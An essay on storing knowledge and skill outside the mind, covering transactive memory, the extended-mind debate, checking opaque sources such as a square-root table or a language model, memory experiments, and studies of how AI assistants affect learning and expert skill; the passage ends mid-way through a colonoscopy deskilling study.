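# Delegating Knowledge to External Tools, and Whether People Can Improve What They Do Not Understand

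## What it means to have knowledge outside one's head

People keep much of what they know outside their heads, in notebooks, libraries, other people and machines. Psychologists have studied this habit as a feature of memory, and philosophers have asked how it affects a person's claim to know something. Most recently, people have begun to store knowledge in neural networks, computer programs that acquire their abilities from examples instead of from written instructions. All of this raises the practical question of whether people can improve something, rely on it in their own work or find its faults without knowing how it works. Answering it requires distinguishing between the several abilities that the word "know" covers.

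### Holding, looking up, doing and understanding

Samuel Johnson divided knowledge into two kinds, knowing a subject and knowing where to find information on it. *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (Wegner, Erber and Raymond, 1991), a study of how couples remember, opens with his remark. Johnson's division leaves out skill and understanding. Someone who has memorised that mayonnaise contains egg yolk, oil and a little vinegar knows a fact. Someone with a cookery book can look that fact up, which works just as well while the book is at hand. Someone who makes the sauce every Sunday by following steps a parent taught them has a skill. None of the three needs to understand why the oil has to go in slowly.

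Understanding something means being able to predict how it will behave when conditions change, explain why, and repair it. A cook who understands mayonnaise can predict that it will split if all the oil goes in at once. The cook can also explain that yolk keeps droplets of oil apart only while the whisk can break the oil up fast enough, and can repair the split sauce by beating it, a little at a time, into a fresh yolk. A feeling of insight does not count as understanding, because people can have it and still be unable to do any of these things. People can also have one of these abilities without another. A mechanic may repair an engine by swapping parts until it runs, with no idea what was wrong, and a student may recite an explanation and then predict wrongly in a new case. Understanding also has a limited range, so a cook who understands how to make a bowl of mayonnaise may not understand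 how to make it in a factory.

### Where the knowledge goes

Offloading is the use of something outside the head, such as a note, a search engine or a program, to do part of a mental task. An external store is any record or device from which people retrieve what they have not memorised. In long multiplication on paper, the person supplies the single-digit products and the rule for carrying, and the paper holds the intermediate figures. A pocket calculator also applies the rule, so the person has to keep much less in their head. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) gives an example from David Kirsh and Paul Maglio's work on Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees on the screen takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button, while turning it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players often press the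 button to find out whether a shape will fit, which is faster than working it out in their heads.

People also store knowledge in one another. The psychologist Daniel Wegner used the term transactive memory for a shared memory in which each member of a group remembers some things and, for the rest, remembers who knows them. Wegner (1995), in *A Computer Network Model of Human Transactive Memory*, explains that members must learn who knows what, leave new items to the right person and coordinate retrieval. Wegner and colleagues had already tested the idea on 59 dating couples. Some people worked with their partner and others with a stranger from another couple; each pair studied 64 sentences on seven topics in silence, expecting a joint test. Without assigned topics, couples recalled 31.4 items between them and strangers 27.6 (or 25.4, as the paper gives two means). When the experimenters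 told each person which topics to remember, couples recalled only 23.8, while strangers recalled 30 or more. The imposed plan seems to have conflicted with a division of labour that the couples already had. The couples' lead without assigned topics was small, and Wegner and colleagues do not call it robust; there is much stronger evidence for their drop under the imposed plan. The researchers suggest that people who lose a partner lose the partner's facts and also, for a while, their own habits of noticing and storing information. Wegner later counted the internet as part of such a memory, according to Harvard Magazine's *Daniel Wegner finds that access to information online changes memory function*, whereas *Transactive Memory Reconstructed* accepts that some groups have shared memory but finds little reason to think that internet use extends the mind.

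Clark and Chalmers make the stronger claim that an outside store can be part of a person's mind. They argue that a process that would count as thinking inside the head also counts as thinking outside it. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook. He decides to visit the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who remembers the address, walks there too. The notebook guides Otto as memory guides Inga, so on their view Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. They think the case is clear because Otto uses the notebook constantly, finds entries easily, accepts them automatically and has consciously endorsed them before; the internet would probably fail several of these conditions. The main objection is that connecting an object to a thinker does not make it part of the thinking.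 Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, joke that on Clark's view a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006), Clark denies that this undermines the argument, and the original case did rest on how the notebook guides Otto's actions, not merely on its connection to him. Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, also reject the charge of fallacy but think it raises a fair question about when thinking does spread across a connected system. They answer that the system as a whole must take responsibility for the meaning of what it does.

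A person who depends on experts may be unable to understand what he or she claims to know. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argues that laymen have good reasons to believe a claim if they have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it. The laymen's reasons concern the expert's training and inquiry, and add nothing to the evidence for the claim itself. Hardwig's hardest case is someone who learns from an eminent physicist that a quark is a fundamental particle, without knowing what a quark is. Experts also depend on one another. A 1983 physics paper on charmed particles had 99 authors, about 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things at second hand, perhaps without fully understanding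 them, or the knower is the community and not any single member. A layman can check an expert by asking other experts, but this only lengthens the chain of dependence, and where the best experts disagree, the layman may have no way left to check.

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the steps that matter to its result. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible ever to know them all. Humphreys had in mind computer simulations, whose calculations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice. Opacity depends on the person and the time. A refrigerator is opaque to most owners but much less so to the engineer who repairs it, and a proof that baffles a student in October may be clear by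 June. Opacity concerns the process rather than the result, so someone can know nothing about how a number was produced and still be able to tell that it is right.

### Improving, building on and auditing a table of square roots

Suppose someone owns a printed table of square roots but does not know how its maker produced it. The maker may have worked out each entry by hand, copied an older table or used a machine. The entry beside the number 2 is 1.4142.

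Auditing something means finding out, with stated confidence, whether it has a fault that matters. The owner multiplies 1.4142 by itself and gets 1.99996, which is close to 2. Whether it is close enough depends on the use. For all four decimals to be right, the true root must lie between 1.41415 and 1.41425. Their squares are about 1.99982 and 2.00010, and 2 lies between them, so the owner can be certain that the entry is correct to its last figure. If the printer had swapped two digits and set 1.4412, the square would have been about 2.077, and the owner would have caught the mistake.

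Building on a result means using it in something new without working it out again. The owner wants the diagonal of a square floor with sides of 5 metres, multiplies 5 by 1.4142 and gets 7.071 metres. This also multiplies any error in the entry by five. Rounding in the fourth decimal puts the diagonal out by at most a quarter of a millimetre, which is too small to matter in carpentry, but the misprint would have put it out by 13 centimetres. Someone using the entry this way doesn't need to know the maker's method but does need a limit on the entry's error, which the audit has supplied.

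To improve a thing is to change it so that it does better on some measure, and the measured outcome is its score. Here the score is the gap between the entry's square and 2, the smaller the better. The owner divides 2 by 1.4142, gets 1.41422712, and takes the average of the two numbers, 1.41421356. The gap shrinks from about 0.00004 to less than 0.00000001. The reason is within reach of anyone with school algebra. Two positive numbers whose product is 2 cannot both lie below the root or both above it, so the root is somewhere between them. If the entry is *x* and the root is *r*, the average misses the root by

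(*x* − *r*)² / 2*x*,

and the square of a small error is a very much smaller one. The same step would have mended most of the misprint, turning 1.4412 into 1.4145.

After all this, the owner knows no more about the table's maker than before. The owner could correct a misprint but could not explain how it arose or predict which other entries share the fault, and so would fail two of the tests for understanding the table. But the owner understands squaring, and so can check the entries without understanding their source. In Hardwig's terms, the owner now has evidence for the claim itself and need not ask who made the table.

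### When such a check exists

The substitution works because the definition of "square root" determines which answer is right, whoever produced it, and because squaring a number is easier than extracting a root. Much useful knowledge lacks one of these advantages or the other. The owner of a tide table can compare it with the sea, but only after the tide has come in. Hardwig believed that his irregular heartbeat was a premature ventricular contraction, but a patient in that position has no simple calculation for checking the diagnosis and would need roughly the doctor's knowledge to find out whether it is right. The physicists' measurement could in principle be checked by anyone able to repeat the work, which belonged to a series of experiments costing perhaps 10 million dollars.

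Even a good check covers only the entries and properties it tests. Finding one entry correct doesn't show that the next one is, so the owner of a table with a thousand entries must either square them all or square a sample and accept some doubt about the rest. The number −1.4142 also passes the squaring test, even though it would give the floor a negative diagonal. And people must do the checking. Clark and Chalmers count Otto's automatic acceptance of his notebook among the features that make it resemble a memory, but a person who accepts every entry automatically is no longer checking them. They imagine a Twin Otto who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake and therefore walks there.

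### How a neural network differs from a table

A neural network is a large collection of numbers, linked by simple arithmetic, that turns an input such as a sentence or a photograph into an output. The maker of a table chose a method and could have written it down for the buyer, but nobody chooses the numbers in a network one by one. Instead, engineers write a training program that scores the network's outputs, by comparing them with examples or in some other way, and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the numbers to raise the score. The engineers know the training program and can print out every number in the finished network, but they did not write its contents, and no author can state what those contents are.

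Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, applies the idea of opacity to large language models, the networks behind chatbots. He argues that neither users nor engineers can follow the steps to an output as it appears, and that it is far from obvious that they could always do so afterwards. This makes failures harder to fix and to learn from. Air crash investigators can often use the flight recorder and the wreckage to trace the part that failed. After a failure that involved a language model, investigators may establish that its output contributed but still be unsure what in the instructions or the internal state produced that output. Schliesser's argument is philosophical and has no measurements to support it, and in reply to a reader he allows that later developments may make the internal steps easier to audit. Methods for reading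 networks already recover some of what they contain, but it remains open whether the rest is opaque only for now or essentially opaque in Humphreys's stronger sense.

The squaring test works equally well when the source is opaque. A person who gets 1.4142 from a language model for the square root of 2 can square it, just as the owner of the table did. If the same person asks the model to summarize a long contract, the surest way to check the summary is to read the contract, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

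## Keeping facts in writing and search instead of memory

One of the earliest surviving complaints about storing knowledge outside the mind is about writing. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, from the fourth century BC, Socrates tells how the Egyptian god Theuth presented his inventions, including letters, to King Thamus (274c to 275b). Theuth promised that letters would make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memory. Thamus answered that the inventor of an art is not the best judge of how it will affect its users. He said that people who learned letters would stop exercising their memory because they would rely on external marks, and that Theuth had mistaken an aid to reminding for an aid to memory. He predicted that students would read a great deal without a teacher, wrongly believe that they knew it, and become tiresome company.

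Thamus predicts that people who rely on writing will remember less and will not notice, because they will mistake their reminders for wisdom. "Remember less" could mean that people fail to store the particular facts they have written down, or that their memory as a whole weakens from lack of use. Psychologists have tested whether people store such facts and whether they overrate what they know. The experiments described here cannot show whether memory as a whole weakens, since most lasted less than an hour.

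### When it pays to memorise

The usual explanation is that people make less effort to memorize what they expect to be able to look up. Someone who expects to find a number saved in their phone tomorrow has little reason to rehearse it today, so they remember less of the number, or none of it, and only remember that it is in the phone.

Whether this is sensible depends on what the alternatives cost. Suppose that learning a fact takes an effort *e*, that a person will need the fact *n* times, and that each look-up costs *r*. On each occasion the store fails with probability *p*, and a failure costs *L*. Relying on the store then costs *r* + *pL* per use on average, so it pays to memorise when

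*e* < *n*(*r* + *pL*).

Suppose a fact takes 60 seconds to learn and will be needed five times. If one look-up in fifty fails and each failure wastes 300 seconds, failures add 6 seconds to every look-up on average. With a notebook that takes 8 seconds to consult, five look-ups take 5 × (8 + 6) = 70 seconds, so memorising is faster. With a phone that takes 2 seconds, they take 5 × (2 + 6) = 40 seconds, which is 20 seconds less than memorising. The two methods take equal time when a look-up takes 6 seconds, before counting failures. A faster search engine can therefore reduce how much a sensible person memorises, even if their memory is as good as ever. Reliability matters too, because memorising becomes faster than using the 2-second phone once more than one look-up in thirty fails.

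This rule is only an illustration. It assumes that people never forget what they have learned, and it leaves out the value of knowing a fact before realizing that one needs it. For example, a doctor who has never learned that two drugs interact has no reason to look the interaction up.

People look things up less when doing so is harder. In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021) had people copy a pattern from a model in a window on the screen. One group could reopen the window freely, while a lockout hindered the other. The group with free access opened the window 3.6 times on average, against 2.3 for the lockout group, and studied it for 14 seconds at the start, against 20. They took about a tenth less time to finish (49 seconds against 55) and made about as many errors. On a later memory test, they scored slightly lower for the identity of the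 items, at 10.55 against 10.93.

Habit also affects when people take notes. In *The role of short-term memory, type of practice and metacognitive judgments*, Chiappe, Vu and Tornquist (2025) read out sets of two to ten letters and let people write them down before reporting them. People took more notes as the sets grew longer, and notes helped most with the long sets, much as the rule would predict. But after difficult practice trials, many participants kept writing down even short sets.

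### Four experiments on saved and erased facts

*Google effects on memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011) is the best-known evidence that people remember information less well when they expect to have access to it later. Its four experiments did not all test the same thing.

The first experiment tested whether hard questions make people think of computers. Students answered a block of easy or hard trivia questions, such as whether Benjamin Franklin gave piano lessons. Then, while holding a six-digit number in mind, they pressed a key to show whether a word on the screen was red or blue. People are slower to identify the colour of a word that is already on their mind, because its meaning distracts them. Students responded more slowly to computer words such as "Google" than to words such as "Target", especially after hard questions.

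In the second experiment, people typed 40 trivia statements into a computer. Some believed the computer would save the statements, and others believed it would erase them. Those who expected the statements to be erased recalled more of them. The difference remained when people were told to remember the statements.

In the third experiment, according to National Geographic's *The extended mind – how Google affects our memories*, 28 students typed statements and were told after each one that the computer had saved it, saved it in a specific folder or erased it. They later saw 30 statements, half of them subtly altered, and had to pick out the ones they had typed. They were best at recognising the ones they believed the computer had erased.

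The fourth experiment tested whether people remembered a statement better than where it was saved. The computer saved each statement in one of several folders, and people remembered the folder more often than the statement. This fits the idea of transactive memory, in which people remember who or what holds a fact, but the comparison was uneven because choosing among a few folders after a prompt is easier than recalling a whole statement unaided.

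When the work appeared, The Psychologist pointed out that people might have behaved the same way without the internet, if they had written the statements in a notebook or told them to a friend. The statements were also ones that few people would want to remember, such as the international dialling code for Antarctica.

### Which experiment failed to replicate

The two best-known replications repeated only the first experiment, the colour-naming test, and it failed in both. Camerer and colleagues (2018) included it among 21 social science experiments they repeated from *Nature* and *Science*. FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records this replication as a failure. The difference was in the same direction as in the original study, but the probability of one at least as large arising by chance was 0.26 in the first round, with 104 people, and 0.45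 after a second round brought the total to 234.

Sparrow objected to the design. Camerer's team had received no materials from the original researchers. They asked people to memorise one number per block of words, whereas Sparrow had used a new number for every word. They also showed words repeatedly and kept computer terms from the original, which dated from 2006, when people still searched with Altavista and Lycos.

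*No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”* (2020) reports how a German group redesigned the test to address these complaints. The group chose up-to-date words, had 31 people confirm that the words suggested the internet, showed each word once and set a new number every time. The main analysis covered 89 of the 117 people tested. After hard questions, they took 821 milliseconds to respond to computer words and 825 to other words, with no sign of the extra delay. The data were about five times as likely if the effect did not exist as if it did. Most participants who answered a closing question said they would normally look up a hard question online, and the result was much the same for them alone. However, response times varied widely and each person saw each word only once, so the test could have missed a small effect.

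The German group also found faults in the original statistics. The sample was either 46 or 69 people, and the published figures fit neither number exactly. The main result depended on comparing "Google" and "Yahoo" with "Target" and "Nike", and the original paper gave no reason for singling out those four words.

These failures count against the claim that hard questions automatically bring the internet to mind. They don't test whether people store less of what they expect to find again, which is the claim that matters for Thamus's complaint. Researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, tested that claim in 2021. According to the McGill Office for Science and Society's *Digital Amnesia Has Been Exaggerated*, they found that people remembered erased statements better only after a practice run had shown that saving worked. This condition makes sense, since people shouldn't rely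 on a computer that may lose the fact. But Sparrow and her colleagues had found their effect without a practice run, and nobody has explained why. The evidence suggests that expecting to have access to particular facts can reduce memory for them, at least when people have reason to trust the place they are stored, but how much it does so outside the laboratory is unknown.

### Mistaking access for knowledge

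Thamus's second prediction, that people confuse their reminders with wisdom, has firmer support. Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) asked some people to search the internet for explanations of everyday things. A control group read the same answer without searching for it, as the World Economic Forum's *How the internet makes us feel smarter than we are* (2015) describes. Everyone then rated how well they understood unrelated subjects, so nothing they had just read could justify a higher rating. The searchers still rated themselves substantially higher, though the groups had not differed beforehand. The effect appeared even when the search did not find a full answer.

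Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, replicated this in four experiments, again comparing people who searched for explanations with people who only read them. The searchers' higher confidence does not by itself prove they were mistaken, because they might conceivably have judged themselves more accurately than the readers did. Ward (2021), in *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own*, comes closer to showing an error. People who used Google to answer general knowledge questions became more confident in their own memory and overestimated how much they would know without the internet.

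People who mistake facts they can look up for facts they remember feel that they understand something they cannot predict, explain or repair. They also see no need to memorise those facts, or to keep a second copy in case the first one disappears.

### Chatbot summaries against web search

Later in the *Phaedrus*, Socrates complains that a written text cannot answer a reader's questions. A chatbot can, and it also does some of the choosing, comparing and combining of pages that a search engine leaves to the reader. If people learn partly by doing that work, they may learn less from a good summary than from a list of links.

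In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, Melumad and Yun (2025) compared learning from a chatbot's summaries with learning through ordinary web search, in seven online and laboratory experiments with 10,462 participants. Participants learned about a topic in one of these ways and wrote advice about it for someone else. The researchers judged depth of knowledge from participants' own reports, human ratings and automatic analysis of the text. Chatbot users gained shallower knowledge, wrote less informative advice and felt less invested in it. In one experiment, 1,501 evaluators rated the advice without knowing where it came from. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that these evaluators found the chatbot users' advice less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and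 were less willing to follow it.

The difference remained when Melumad and Yun gave roughly 800 people a version of ChatGPT that supplied web links. Only about one participant in four clicked on a link, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it's shallow*, so the experiment does not show what people would learn if they read the linked pages.

PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that the researchers paid participants regardless of the quality of their advice, and that people who care about the outcome might behave differently. Written advice is also an indirect measure of knowledge. People may know more than they write, and chatbot users, who cared less about their advice, may have left out more of what they knew.

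*Learning by Chatting?* (Mittal, Blodgett and Liao, 2026) reports a longer study that used a knowledge test instead. For eight days, participants used either ChatGPT or Google to learn about nutrition and meal planning for at least ten minutes a day, and kept a diary of how they looked for information. The final test had nine multiple-choice and four open questions. Some were factual, others asked participants to judge or improve a meal plan, and one asked them to write a three-day plan. The ChatGPT group did worse on average, especially on the questions that required critical judgement.

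The diaries suggest two reasons. ChatGPT tended to give people ready-made solutions instead of the principles behind them, and the conversation led them to ask narrower questions, so they explored less of the subject. A person with a finished meal plan can follow it without learning how to change it when the shops run out of lentils. But the experiment covered only one topic, and Mittal and colleagues told the Google group to switch off the AI summaries that now appear above many search results. Many people who search today see those summaries, so what they do falls between the two conditions.

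Research on education is more favourable. *The calculator analogy* reviews four meta-analyses from 2025, each pooling many studies, and finds that they generally link the use of language models to moderate or large gains in achievement and knowledge. These findings need not conflict with the experiments on search. A pupil whose teacher sets a task for the chatbot is in a different position from an adult who asks it a question and moves on, and the education research compares chatbots with ordinary lessons rather than with web search. The experiments by Melumad and Yun and by Mittal support the narrower claim that people who inform themselves without guidance tend to learn less from a summary than from finding and combining the sources.

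### What people do with the memory they save

Theuth claimed that writing would help memory, and experiments support him in one respect. In *Saving-Enhanced Memory*, Storm and Stone (2015) had people study one list of words on a computer and then a second. On some trials people saved the first list before turning to the second, and on others they deleted it. They remembered more of the second list when they had saved the first, probably because old material interferes with new, and people who have saved the old material can stop trying to remember it. The benefit disappeared when saving was unreliable or when the first list was too short to interfere (only two words, according to Scientific American).

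Saving a list on paper also helps people remember the next one. Flusberg and Ramos (2018), in *Saving-enhanced memory in the real world*, gave 50 students printed lists of ten words and had them either save the first list in a folder or shred it. Students recalled an average of 3.89 words from the second list after saving the first and 3.29 after shredding it, a gain of about 18 per cent. This was a medium-sized effect (0.47 standard deviations), smaller than the 0.72 to 0.93 in Storm and Stone's experiments, which had 20 to 24 people in the key condition. It did not depend on whether students normally took notes by hand or on a keyboard. Fellers and Storm (2024), in *The saving enhanced memory effect can be observed when only a subset*, found that saving helped even when people saved only some of the items.

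External aids also improved performance overall in the memory experiments that Burnett and Richmond (2025) pooled in *Meta-analytic investigations of the effect of cognitive offloading on memory-based task performance*. The benefit was larger when experimenters made people use the aid than when people could choose, perhaps because some who would have gained from it chose not to use it. Offloading also narrowed the differences between people's scores. Notes may give the most help to people who remember least, but scores would also bunch together if nearly everyone with notes came close to full marks. These results concern how well people do a task with the aid, not what they retain when it is gone.

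It is harder to say what people do with the capacity they free. Storm and Stone suggested that saving might also help with thinking and problem solving, which The Psychologist described as speculation. *Saving-enhanced performance* later tested a similar idea in experiments published in 2019, and found that people did better on demanding mental tasks after saving what they had studied. So researchers have measured a use for the freed memory, but only over the next few minutes and on tasks the researchers chose. None of these experiments followed people who had stopped memorising phone numbers or dates to see whether they learned anything else instead.

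The measured losses are just as limited. In the pattern-copying experiment, people remembered a fraction of an item less and saved six seconds, and whether that is worthwhile depends on whether they will need the pattern again. Trust in the store seems to produce both the loss and the gain. Storm and Stone's participants learned the second list better only when they could rely on the computer to keep the first, and the Santa Cruz participants remembered saved statements less well only after they had seen that saving worked. If both results hold, people cannot get the benefit without remembering the saved fact less well, and they are most vulnerable when a store that has always worked fails for the first time.

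## Handing reasoning and skilled work to automated tools

Someone who loses a saved phone number can recover it by finding another copy. A skill is harder to recover because people acquire it by doing the work, including doing it badly. A cook who has to work out why a mayonnaise split and fix it gets practice in predicting, explaining and repairing. A machine that doses the oil perfectly makes good mayonnaise every time, so its owner doesn't get that practice.

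People who delegate a procedure give up the memory of it, as they would with a fact, and also give up chances to get better at it. Psychologists distinguish performance, which is how well someone does while practising, from learning, which is what remains after a delay and in new conditions. Recalling things unaided and correcting errors make practice feel harder but often make the learning last longer (Fan, 2026, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*). A tool that takes over this effort can raise performance while reducing learning.

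A tool might keep a beginner from acquiring a skill or cause an expert to lose one. The best-known argument is about experts, but researchers have much better evidence about beginners.

### Bainbridge's operator

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote about the people who monitor automated industrial processes. Designers may regard these operators as unreliable and inefficient, and try to do without them. Inner Airmanship's *isnt it ironic dont you think* (2018) quotes the two ironies she saw in this attitude. The first is that designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems. The second is that operators are left with whatever tasks the designers cannot think how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection with little support for any of them.

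One task left to the operator is to check that the automatic system is working and, if it isn't, to call a more experienced colleague or take over. Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to diagnose the fault. In studies Bainbridge cited, experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with as few adjustments as possible, while inexperienced operators made the output swing above and below the target. Manual skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring a machine may handle the controls like a beginner.

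Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) points out that the operator may also have to take over at short notice, when they have not been following events closely and something has already gone wrong. The operator then needs more skill than usual, despite having had less practice. Andrew Clark's *Ironies of Automation* quotes Bainbridge's conclusion that the human contribution may become more crucial as the control system becomes more advanced.

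Suppose an operator used to correct a process 100 times a year, including two emergencies. If a machine takes over the 98 routine corrections, the operator handles only the two emergencies and no longer gets practice on easier cases. Automation can still be the better choice. If the machine also cuts emergencies from two a year to one every five years, and the chance that the operator mishandles one rises from 10 to 50 per cent, then mishandled emergencies fall from one every five years to one every ten. The loss of skill matters more when the tool still fails often, or when a person has to judge every piece of its work.

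The studies of operators compared experienced people with inexperienced ones and did not follow anyone whose skill was fading, so the decline in skill was an inference. Programmers who learn their trade with an AI tool may never learn to work without it, unlike operators who once ran the plant by hand.

### Learning a programming library with an AI assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how an AI assistant affects people who have to learn something new to finish a job. They worked through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The main experiment had 52 participants. Most were professional or freelance programmers, and more than half had at least seven years' experience. None had used Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) that lets a program run several tasks at once.

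Participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and then a routine that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions and web search. Half of them, chosen at random, could also question an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution to either task. Afterwards, everyone took a 27-point quiz without AI, with 14 questions on finding bugs, reading code and the ideas behind Trio.

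The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average, a difference of 0.738 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about once in a hundred such experiments. Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 17 per cent, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15. The assistant did not clearly save time (*p* = 0.39), and some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for it. It did help people finish, since everyone who had it completed the second task and four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

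The people without AI made more errors, a median of three, compared with one for those who had it. Many were typing mistakes, but some involved Trio itself. For example, a programmer who leaves out the word "await" gets a warning that a routine was never awaited, and to fix it must learn that calling such a routine only prepares it to run. The gap in quiz scores was widest on the questions about finding faults, as one would expect if people learn from errors. But Shen and Tamkin did not plan this comparison in advance or assign errors to people at random, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. Spending longer on the code doesn't seem to be enough, since people who retyped the assistant's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it and scored about the same.

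Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the people with the assistant by how they had used it.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
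| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

Weighted by the number of people, these scores average about 51 per cent, which implies an average of 66 or 67 for the group without AI. The seven people who asked only about concepts did about as well as that group, in about the same time. The four who had the AI write everything saved roughly three and a half minutes. Those who kept asking it to fix their code learned least and took the longest.

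The people with the assistant seem to have noticed some of this. They rated their own learning lower than the others did, and some said they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. People who search the web for explanations tend to overrate what they know, so these lower ratings are encouraging, though they may only reflect the difficult quiz the participants had just taken.

### What survives the objections

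The size of the effect is uncertain because each group had only 26 people. By a rough calculation, the true gap could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. An earlier trial with 20 people also found lower scores with AI, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it did not measure what people would remember a month later. Fan describes an experiment by Barcaui (2025) that gave people a surprise test after 45 days. Those who had studied with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way. The programmers also had little reason to learn. Shen and Tamkin paid them a flat fee and told them to work as fast as they could, and none of them needed Trio for their job. Someone who expects to use a library for years might ask the assistant better questions.

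GPT-4o could already solve both tasks completely, so its age matters less than it may seem. The way people work has changed more. Newer tools can write, run and correct code with little human involvement, and Shen and Tamkin expect such tools to reduce learning further. They have not tested this, and a better model might also give better explanations to people who ask for them.

The most serious objection to the table is that people chose how to use the assistant, so those who stopped to ask why the code worked might have scored well anyway. Each row also has only two to seven people, so one or two able programmers could change its average a lot. The table therefore can't show that a person who delegates everything would score 86 per cent if told to ask questions afterwards. But the assistant itself was assigned at random, so the difference in average scores between people with and without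 it does show that, for these tasks and this quiz, having it available caused people to learn less.

### Hints, answers and exams without AI

To test whether the way people use a tool matters, Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned different versions of an AI chatbot to high-school mathematics students, in a trial of about a thousand students published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to Fan, students who practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17 per cent worse on an exam taken without AI. Students who used the same model with instructions to give hints instead of solutions did 127 per cent better in practice and showed no statistically detectable loss on the exam. The hints seem to have prevented most of the harm, but even a very large improvement in practice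 did not lead to better exam results.

Students' results depend heavily on whether they can use AI in the exam. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning in programming* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies of programming courses with 1,069 students. Overall, students who had learned with AI scored 0.14 standard deviations higher than those who had not, a difference that chance could easily explain. They were ahead by 0.76 when the exam allowed AI and behind by 0.06 when it did not, though the true figure for exams without AI could plausibly be anything from a loss of 0.36 to a gain of 0.24. Some of the large gains reported in other reviews of AI in education may also come from tests in which students could use AI.

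The loss of 0.74 standard deviations in the experiment with Trio is well outside the range that Maier and colleagues found for exams without AI. The studies they reviewed covered whole courses, often over several weeks, and a student who delegates one exercise may still learn from the next. However, only four of the ten studies were true experiments, and an average near zero can combine gains in some courses with losses in others. The search for studies ended in December 2025, before Shen and Tamkin published their experiment.

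In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what people do while help is available. They asked 124 people to put six objects in order using five logical clues. Everyone worked alone before and after a 20-minute middle phase. During that phase, one group had no help, while the other two could ask a simulated AI for the correct position of one object. Asking deducted either 0.1 or 0.18 points, and a solved puzzle earned one point.

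The number of objects that people placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without help, 1.66 in the group with expensive help and 1.32 in the group with cheap help. The evidence that cheap help slowed improvement is weak, since the result passed only a lenient statistical test. In the final phase the groups were equally accurate, but the cheap-help group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without help.

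After Wu and colleagues adjusted for people's initial ability, the share of time people spent on a puzzle before first asking for help predicted who improved, but the number of requests did not. In their statistical model, one more minute of independent work out of the 20 was associated with 1.5 per cent higher accuracy and 2.5 per cent faster answers later. This suggests that trying before asking matters, but nobody assigned people to try first, and those who persisted may have been better learners for other reasons. The uncertainty range for the link also nearly included zero.

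People can also learn from an AI tool and perform better afterwards without it. Fan reports that Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave some of their 211 participants an assistant, which raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, and that most of the gain remained after a week. The gains were concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost theirs when it was taken away. Call-centre workers whose AI assistant broke down still handled chats faster than they had before they first got it, though they may simply have picked up good answers from seeing so many.

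### Whether doctors lose a skill they already have

All these people were learning something. Studying how experts lose a skill is harder, because researchers need to measure the same people's unaided work before and after they start using a tool. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of such a loss among doctors.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) published that study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*. It concerned colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the inside of the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres had introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but doctors there still did some examinations without it. Budzyń's team compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 from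 the three months after, all performed by the same 19 experienced doctors. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the later ones.

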